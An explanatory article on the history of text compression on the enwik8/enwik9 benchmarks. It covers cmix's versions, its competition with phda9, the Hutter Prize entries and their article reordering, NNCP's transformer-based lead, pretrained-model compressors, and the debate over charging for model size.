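The final mixer combines the predictions using PAQ's weighted log-odds, with three layers of weights instead of paq8l's two. Knoll kept PAQ's way of selecting and training the weights, but gave each group of weights its own learning rate, which declines during compression. Secondary symbol estimation then corrects the mixed probability, and the arithmetic coder uses the result. Decompression takes about as long as compression.

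### What each version gained

Knoll released 21 versions in ten years. The enwik9 totals below include the decompressor.

| Version | Released | Main known change | Compressed enwik8 (bytes) | Total on enwik9 (bytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v1 | April 2014 | First release | 16,076,381 | 128,926,723 |
| v2 | May 2014 | More memory and time | 15,863,623 | 126,633,724 |
| v11 | July 2016 | Shelwien's PPM model | 15,566,358 | 123,150,215 |
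| v12 | November 2016 | LSTM | 15,440,186 | 121,894,377 |
| v18 | August 2019 | Six versions of further changes | 14,838,332 | 115,923,328 |
| v19 | August 2021 | Article reordering, other changes from prize entries | 14,837,987 | 111,694,417 |
| v21 | September 2024 | Changes from the prize entry fx2-cmix | 14,623,723 | 108,244,767 |

Versions often differed in several ways, so the table cannot show exactly what any one change contributed. Version 12, which added the LSTM, reduced the total size by 1.0% and increased compression time by about half, from 105 to 159 hours. The next six versions reduced the total size by another 4.9%, including any gain from Knoll's improvements to the LSTM.

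On its own, an LSTM of this kind was a mediocre compressor. Knoll's lstm-compress v3, which uses no other models, has a total of 174,018,974 bytes, which is 43% larger than cmix v12's total and also much larger than that of the PPM program ppmonstr. lstm-compress uses only 9 MB of memory, so it cannot store statistics on millions of contexts as PAQ does. A weak predictor can still improve a mixture if it does well where the other models do badly, and the result for version 12 suggests that the LSTM did. Knoll and others later got much better results with larger LSTMs running on graphics processors.

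Version 19 saved 4.2 million bytes (3.6%) on enwik9 compared with version 18, but only 345 bytes on enwik8. The likely reason is a preprocessing step that reorders the articles in enwik9. A copy of cmix's instructions at Ecosyste.ms describes this step as a separate program with its own list of the new article order. Most of the gain therefore probably came from preparing this particular file rather than from better prediction in general. Version 21 improved on version 20 by 0.9% on enwik8 and 1.7% on enwik9.

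Version 21 takes about 623,000 nanoseconds per byte, or a little over a week for enwik9, and uses 31 GB of memory. It ranked second in Mahoney's table of 25 March 2026.

### Competition with phda9

cmix held first place for more than three years after May 2014. It then alternated in first place with phda9, the public version of Rhatushnyak's 2017 prize entry, until August 2019. Rhatushnyak released phda9 without source code. The dates below, apart from the first, are release dates.

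| Lead from | Program | Total on enwik9 (bytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2018 | phda9 1.0 to 1.5 | 118,700,054, falling to 117,265,558 |
| 6 October 2018 | cmix v16 | 117,138,156 |
| 20 October 2018 | phda9 1.6 and 1.7 | 117,081,257, falling to 116,984,148 |
| 24 March 2019 | cmix v17 | 116,602,534 |
| 4 July 2019 | phda9 1.8 | 116,587,793 |
| 2 August 2019 | cmix v18 | 115,923,328 |

In July 2019, phda9 led cmix v17 by only 14,741 bytes, but it ran about seven times as fast and used a quarter of the memory. A large collection of models was evidently not necessary to reach this level of compression. Knoll's cmix v18 then held first place until a transformer overtook it in January 2021.

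### The Hutter Prize entries

In 2020 Hutter moved his prize from enwik8 to enwik9 and raised the prize fund and the time and memory limits tenfold. The rules allow 10 GB of memory, 100 GB of disk space and no graphics processor. The time limit is 70,000/T hours, where T is the computer's score on the Geekbench 5 speed test. The prize's Intel test machine has a single-core score of 1,427, so its limit is 49 hours. The full cmix exceeds the time and memory limits.

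According to the Hutter Prize FAQ, Hutter set the limits to reward better algorithms rather than the purchase of more hardware. He restricts entries to a single processor core and excludes graphics processors because they favour methods that run many identical calculations in parallel.

The baseline was phda9 1.8. Nobody beat it for nearly a year, so from January 2021 Hutter eased the target by 5,000 bytes a day. Artemiy Margaritov's starlit then beat the original target by 1.1%, enough to win even without the easing. Prize totals include the compressor as well as the self-extracting archive, so the totals below are slightly larger than those in Mahoney's ranking.

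| Entry date | Program | Entrant | Prize total (bytes) | Award (euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 May 2021 | starlit | Artemiy Margaritov | 115,352,938 | 9,000 |
| 16 July 2023 | fast-cmix | Saurabh Kumar | 114,156,155 | 5,187 |
| 2 February 2024 | fx-cmix | Kaido Orav | 112,578,322 | 6,911 |
| 3 September 2024 | fx2-cmix | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 110,793,128 | 7,950 |

Margaritov cut cmix down to fit the limits and reordered the articles so that similar ones follow one another. This helps because the program learns as it goes. If one article about a French composer follows another, the names and phrases they share are recent, and PAQ's models give more weight to recent text. Statistics on those phrases are also less likely to have been lost from a full table. After decompression, the program sorts the articles by title to restore the original order, so the archive does not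 have to store that order.

*cmix-hp* (Knoll, 2021) is a modified starlit with one very large PPM model, which it keeps partly on disk to save memory. Its third version reached 114,130,141 bytes in August 2021 but does not appear among the prize's winners. Kumar's fast-cmix, a faster program derived from starlit and cmix-hp, won two years later with a slightly larger total.

Orav and Knoll (2024) made a new article order for *fx2-cmix*, the latest winner, using a neural network trained on other text. The network turned each article into 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, so that articles on similar subjects received similar numbers. The t-SNE method reduced each embedding to a single number, which put the articles in a line. They then divided the line into clusters and kept the original order within each cluster. Finally, they manually moved some kinds of page, such as image and disambiguation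 pages, to the end.

They also added more English grammar to the program. It reduces words to their stems and recognises word types such as articles, conjunctions and prepositions. One of its models leaves many of these small words out of its context, so the context can reach back to earlier nouns and verbs. Orav and Knoll credit the new word types with large improvements in compression. Mahoney had predicted in 2006 that learning from text would do better than hand-written knowledge. These programs do learn nearly all their statistics from the file, but hand-written rules still improved them nearly twenty years later.

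Two further submissions appeared in 2026. Ibrahim Marcouch built cmix-lex on fx2-cmix, and *cmix-obias* builds on cmix-lex. According to the description of cmix-obias, a 76% gain in speed made time for a larger LSTM with 256 cells. The program also contains a small pretrained correction network whose weights take up 23,002 bytes. The description gives no total size. As of 27 June 2026, the Hutter Prize page named no ninth winner and still listed fx2-cmix as the record. The next winner needed a total below 109,685,197 bytes.

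### Tuning for a single file

A list that puts the articles of enwik9 in a better order is useless for any other file. Fraser suspects that recent entries are "heavily overfit to enwik9", although he does not think PAQ8 was. The prize's rules explicitly permit such tuning. If a program wins because its programmers studied one file for years, its score may reflect their skill with that file and be weak evidence of the program's intelligence.

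Hutter replies that rules learned from the data will contribute more than rules written by hand, and that a program able to learn them will also compress other text well. The prize counts the combined size of the compressor and the archive, including any tables, so a word table in both adds at least twice its compressed size to the total.

Orav and Knoll report that fx2-cmix's compressed dictionary takes up 100,088 bytes and its compressed article order 201,043. The dictionary is in both the compressor and the archive, so its size counts twice toward the prize total. The article order counts only once because it is only in the compressor; sorting the articles by title restores their original order. It doesn't count at all in Mahoney's benchmark, which includes only what decompression needs. If reordering accounts for even a tenth of the 4.2 million bytes that cmix v19 saved, it saves more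 bytes than the list adds under either set of rules.

Counting program size toward the score does much less to discourage trial and error. A learning rate takes up a few bytes of code whatever its value, so a programmer can test a thousand values on enwik9 and keep the best one without making the program larger. Similarly, the embedding network learned which subjects belong together from text outside enwik9, but only the resulting article order added to the size of the contestants' entries.

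Results on other files give a rough idea of how far the progress carries over. On enwik8, cmix v20's compressed file is 18% smaller than paq8l's. On the Thomas Hardy novel in the Calgary corpus, cmix reaches 1.82 bits per character, compared with 2.01 for paq8l, a reduction of about 10%. So cmix also compresses text unrelated to Wikipedia better than paq8l does, but by a smaller margin. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the novel is less than a hundredth as long as enwik8 and gives the program less to learn from. On the other hand, the comparison does not count the size of cmix's English dictionary.

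Knoll's gmix, released in November 2024, has a more general design than cmix. Knoll explains in *gmix* that cmix assumes, for example, that spaces usually separate words, while gmix gives no byte a special meaning. He wrote gmix to generate text as well as compress it. cmix generates text badly because it cannot stop learning, so it learns from its own output and soon repeats itself. In gmix, the user can switch learning off.

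On enwik9, gmix has a total of 122,518,098 bytes, 13% more than cmix v21, but it uses about an eighth of the time and memory. Its total is also smaller than the 125,099,359 bytes of paq8px, a current PAQ program with no special treatment of enwik9. gmix's total would have led the benchmark until Knoll added the LSTM to cmix in November 2016.

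## How a transformer took first place

In May 2019, the programmer Fabrice Bellard released NNCP, the compressor that later overtook cmix. PAQ and cmix use neural networks mostly to combine the predictions of models that people wrote. NNCP instead uses a single large network to make every prediction, and that network learns all its English from the file it is compressing.

### How NNCP compresses a file

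*Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* (Bellard, 2019) describes a preprocessor that turns the file into a sequence of symbols, each standing for a string of bytes. It first changes capital letters to lower case and marks each change with an escape code, so "The" and "the" can share a symbol. It then builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining two symbols into a new one. At each step it picks the pair that would save the most space if a symbol's code length depended only on how often the symbol occurs. It also drops symbols that have become too rare. For enwik9, the vocabulary has about 16,000 symbols and compresses to about 60 kB. NNCP derives this vocabulary from the file itself, whereas Rhatushnyak had sorted his dictionaries by hand.

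The network starts untrained. It uses the preceding symbols to assign a probability to every symbol in the vocabulary. After the arithmetic coder codes the symbol that actually comes next, the program adjusts the network's weights to make that symbol more probable in similar places. The probabilities are roughly equal at first, so the first symbol takes about log₂(16,000), or 14 bits. As in PAQ and cmix, the decompressor repeats every prediction and adjustment, here starting from the same untrained network.

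A tiny rounding difference between the computer that compresses the file and the one that decompresses it would eventually change a prediction and corrupt all the text decoded after it. Bellard wrote his own arithmetic library for the first version so that every processor would get identical results. The second version used PyTorch, which guarantees identical results only on the same hardware with the same software.

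The 2019 releases used an LSTM, the kind of network that Knoll had added to cmix. An LSTM has to carry whatever it needs from earlier text in a memory of fixed size. A transformer can look back at the earlier positions themselves. For each position j within reach, it computes a score aⱼ, which depends on how well the content there matches what the current position calls for and on the distance between the two. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the information vⱼ from those positions:

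rⱼ = e^aⱼ / Σ e^aₖ,  output = Σ rⱼvⱼ.

If only two positions are available, with scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Training determines how the network computes these scores, and therefore how much weight it gives to each part of the earlier text. The 2019 transformer computed eight such weighted averages in parallel in each of its six layers.

### What the compressed file contains

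According to Bellard, there is "no need to transmit the model parameters" of NNCP, because the decompressor repeats the training. Two 2026 papers by Roberto Tacconelli mistakenly report that NNCP stores its weights in its output. *Nacrith* lists them as "in-output", and *StateSMix* gives their size as about 10 MB.

The file sizes are consistent with his account. The decompressor of NNCP v3.2 takes up 628,955 bytes. Version 3 had 199 million parameters, which would fit into a program of that size only if each took up a fortieth of a bit. *Nacrith* itself reports that NNCP compresses a 152,089-byte copy of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to 3.96 bits per character. That is about 75,000 bytes, far too few to contain 10 MB of weights. The result is worse than gzip's because the network has hardly begun to learn when such a short file ends.

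The error may come from a line in Bellard's papers. One reason he gives for why his results are not comparable with those of language-model research is that "the model parameters would have to be stored in the compressed file". In context, this seems to refer to the other researchers' models.

### From the LSTM to the transformer

In Bellard's first experiments, the transformer compressed less well than the LSTM, although transformers already had the best results in language modelling. Its output was 7.1% larger on enwik8 and 1.7% larger on enwik9. His plot of the compression rate over the course of enwik9 shows that the transformer learned more slowly but eventually matched or outperformed the LSTM.

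Bellard (2021), in *NNCP v2*, dealt with the slow learning by retraining the network on text it had already coded, an idea he credits to Izacard, Joulin and Grave. After every 500,000 symbols, the program retrains on the last 10 million, so each symbol is used in about 20 rounds of retraining. The decompressor has recovered the same text by then, so it can retrain in the same way. Retraining improves the predictions of later symbols, though it cannot shorten the encoding of earlier ones. To keep the network from memorising the repeated text, the program uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during retraining.

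| NNCP version | Released | Network | Compressed enwik8 (bytes) | Total on enwik9 (bytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First release | 8 May 2019 | LSTM | 16,791,077 | 125,785,029 |
| 2019-11-16 | 16 November 2019 | LSTM | 16,292,774 | 119,405,676 |
| v2 | 3 January 2021 | Transformer | 15,600,675 | 114,317,255 |
| v2.1 | 6 February 2021 | Transformer | 15,020,691 | 112,319,355 |
| v3 | 24 April 2021 | Transformer | 15,206,966 | 110,231,784 |
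| v3.1 | 1 June 2021 | Transformer | 14,969,569 | 108,579,652 |
| v3.2 | 23 October 2023 | Transformer | 14,915,298 | 107,261,318 |

Mahoney's total for v2 includes the decompressor, although he prints the same number in the column for compressed size. Bellard gives a compressed size of 114,217,584 bytes, and adding the 99,671-byte decompressor produces the total in the table.

NNCP v2's total was 1.4% smaller than cmix v18's, which put it in first place, and NNCP has stayed there ever since. Version 2.1 increased the parameters from 56 million to 187 million and reduced the total by a further 1.7%. Version 3 was about the same size as v2.1, but better settings reduced the total by another 1.9%, and it ran three times as fast. In September 2024, cmix v21 achieved a smaller total than NNCP v3.1 and would have regained first place if Bellard had not released NNCP v3.2 eleven months earlier.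 NNCP v3.2 was still first in the table of 25 March 2026.

### Why cmix still wins on enwik8

NNCP v3.2's total on enwik9 is 0.9% smaller than cmix v21's, but its compressed file on enwik8 is 2.0% larger. The most likely reason is that enwik9 is ten times as long, which gives the network more time to benefit from what it has learned. A PAQ model can make a confident prediction after seeing a context once or twice, while a network changes its weights in small steps and needs many examples.

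cmix v21 also reorders the articles of enwik9, which hides part of the effect. A fairer pair is NNCP v2.1 and cmix v18, neither of which reorders them. There, NNCP's compressed file is 1.2% larger on enwik8 and 3.0% smaller on enwik9. Two file sizes cannot establish a trend, and the programs also differ in their dictionaries. Still, the result for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* points the same way, since cmix v21 compresses that short book to 1.63 bits per character.

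Mahoney gave a similar explanation in November 2023. He wrote that context models avoid the slow learning that hurts NNCP's results on enwik8, but lack the deep layers of features that let a network represent abstract concepts. He also thought that the network was too small and should ideally have one parameter for each bit of compressed training data, or about a billion for enwik9.

NNCP v3.2 took 2.8 days on a graphics processor, while cmix v21 took a little over a week on a single thread of an ordinary processor. Bellard acknowledges that even NNCP v2 performs more operations than cmix, but the benchmark's ranking doesn't account for computation. NNCP's first place therefore shows that a transformer can produce the smaller file when computation is not limited, not that it learns more from the same amount of computation.

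### Knoll's LSTM programs

Knoll's tensorflow-compress beat the older kind of compressor without using attention. Like NNCP, it trains a network from scratch during both compression and decompression, but its network is an LSTM. The first version, from July 2020, had a total of 159,805,110 bytes, and the second, two months later, had 127,321,426. Knoll writes in *tensorflow-compress* that the second version updated its weights at every step instead of at intervals and used 16-bit numbers to gain speed. Version 4, from August 2022, has a total of 113,597,696 bytes, smaller than cmix v18's.

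So a large LSTM on a graphics processor could also beat thousands of hand-written models, at least before cmix gained its article reordering. The total for the best transformer, NNCP v3.2, is 5.6% smaller than tensorflow-compress v4's, and Knoll writes that NNCP runs faster on a less powerful graphics processor.

In March 2026 Knoll released jax-compress, the newest program near the top of the table. It is a version of tensorflow-compress for Google's TPU chips that also uses the article order from fx2-cmix. It compressed enwik9 to 113,393,442 bytes in 31 hours, compared with about 80 hours for tensorflow-compress v4. Mahoney's table lists the compressed size as the total, omitting the 60,872-byte decompressor. The correct total is 113,454,314 bytes, which still puts the program in fourth place. Its output was 2.5% smaller than v4's on enwik8 but only 0.1% smaller on enwik9, so the main improvement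 is speed.

### Models trained beforehand

NNCP learns English as it compresses, so its early predictions are bad, and the extra bits they take count toward its total. A model trained in advance avoids those extra bits, but the decompressor then needs the model's weights.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter, measured compression with and without the model's weights included in the compressed size. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to supply the probabilities for an arithmetic coder. Excluding the weights, the compressed size of enwik9 was 8.3% of the original, or 0.664 bits per character. NNCP v3.2's total is 10.7%. Including the weights raised Chinchilla's result to 14,008.3%, because they take up 140 GB and enwik9 is 1 GB. A version with a billion parameters reached 11.3% without the weights and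 211.3% with them.

At these rates, Chinchilla saves about 2.4 bytes per 100 bytes of text compared with NNCP. Even if NNCP's predictions stopped improving, Chinchilla would have to compress about 6 terabytes of similar text, or 6,000 times the size of enwik9, before the savings equaled the size of its weights.

The 8.3% could be too high or too low as a measure of how well Chinchilla predicts unfamiliar text. The model predicted the file in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes, so it could not refer back to the beginning of an article, but its training data may well have included Wikipedia. The paper also notes that for online learning, the size of the training program should be added to the compressed size, instead of the size of the parameters. The benchmark scores NNCP this way.

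Bellard also built a compressor, ts_zip, on a pretrained network of 169 million parameters called RWKV. *ts_zip* reports that the program compresses enwik8 to 13,825,741 bytes and enwik9 to 135,443,237, not counting the weights. The enwik8 result beats both NNCP and cmix, but the enwik9 result is 27% larger than NNCP's compressed file. Between enwik8 and enwik9, ts_zip improves only from 1.11 to 1.08 bits per character, while NNCP improves from 1.19 to 0.85. A small pretrained model starts with a large advantage, but a program that keeps learning from the file can overtake it. Its weights take one byte each, and adding them to ts_zip's enwik9 result gives about 304 million bytes, close to gzip's 322.6 million.

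Tacconelli's Nacrith combines SmolLM2, a pretrained transformer of 135 million parameters, with a simple model that counts short sequences of symbols in the file being compressed. It compresses enwik8 to 11,737,280 bytes, or 0.9389 bits per character, again not counting the weights. The weights take up about 500 MB, five times the size of enwik8.

Much of Nacrith's gain came from a detail of arithmetic coding. The coder has to express probabilities as whole numbers out of a fixed total, and every symbol needs at least 1, or it would have no code. SmolLM2 has 49,152 symbols. With a total of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, these minimums take up 75% of the range. The probabilities the model computed must fit into the remaining quarter, which can make the code for each symbol longer by as much as log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Raising the total to 2²⁴ lowered the result on the first megabyte of enwik8 from 1.82 to 1.30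 bits per character. Using the counting model alone wherever it was confident lowered it further, from 1.29 to 0.90, so statistics from the file itself still helped a pretrained transformer a great deal.

Tacconelli writes that SmolLM2 had almost certainly seen Wikipedia in training. To test for memorisation, he compressed a British government report on deprivation published in October 2025, a year after the model's release. Nacrith reached 0.723 bits per character on the report, compared with 0.918 on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and he concludes that memorisation does not explain most of its performance. The report is also easier to compress, which weakens this comparison. cmix, which has no pretrained language model, improved from 1.63 bits per character on *Alice* to 1.15 on the report. Nacrith's output was 44% smaller than cmix's on *Alice* and 37% smaller on the report, so most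 of its advantage remained on new text. The test is still imperfect because the report belongs to a series and may repeat wording from earlier editions.

### Test scores in language-model research

Language-model researchers also report results on enwik8, often lower than any in Mahoney's table. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) reports 0.97 bits per character, compared with 1.17 for cmix v21. By convention, researchers train on the first 90 million bytes, use the next 5 million to choose settings, and report the result on the last 5 million.

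At 0.97 bits per character, those last 5 million bytes compress to about 606,000 bytes. The research score does not count the other 95 million bytes or the model's weights, although a decompressor could not restore the file without the weights. Researchers may also train the model on the first 90 million bytes as often as they like before the test. NNCP starts untrained and has to predict each part of the file before learning from it. Its score of 1.19 is an average over the whole of enwik8, so it includes the predictions NNCP makes before it has learned much.

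### The dispute over charging for model size

The essayist Gwern argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* that this rule, which he admires as a defence against cheating, has made the prize irrelevant to AI. Modern AI improves through huge models trained on huge collections of text, and no such model can save enough space on a 1 GB file to offset its own size. In his example, a model that is one terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte makes up for its added size only after compressing 800 terabytes of text. He sees almost no influence of the prize on mainstream AI after twenty years, apart from the use of enwik8 and enwik9 as convenient test files.

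Gwern would instead freeze the contestants' programs and test them on text that does not yet exist, such as the next month's edits to Wikipedia. Nobody could have memorised it, so the size of the model would no longer matter. The organisers would limit the computation used for predictions. They would also give every contestant the current champion's predictions and score only the improvement on them, so nobody would have to repeat the champion's work.

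Besides preventing cheating, Mahoney's rule preserves the limit he deliberately set on the text, which is about a lifetime's worth of language. If the size of the model didn't count, a contestant could bring in knowledge from any amount of outside text, and the contest would no longer measure how much a program can learn from a gigabyte. That is a reasonable thing to measure, even if the best AI systems learn from far more.

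Gwern cites NNCP's success as a hint of what happens when the constraints relax, but it supports only part of his case. Mahoney's benchmark drops the Hutter Prize's limits on time and hardware but still counts the decompressor's size, and a transformer still won. The size rule therefore allows neural networks, though it excludes pretraining on outside text.

Predicting future text would meet Mahoney's old objection to a secret test file, since anyone could rerun the frozen programs once the new edits were public. But every round would use different text, so scores from different years would not be directly comparable, whereas a 2006 result on enwik9 can still be compared with a new one.

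Mahoney rates the benchmark's influence more highly than Gwern does. In November 2023 he wrote that its results were "now paying off", since the top compressors used neural networks like those in the new language models. He also stated as fact that natural language can be learned entirely from unlabelled text, which he had called an open question in 2006. Language models have borne out that claim. It is less clear that the benchmark helped to produce them, because Bellard adapted his network from Transformer-XL, which language-model researchers had already published.
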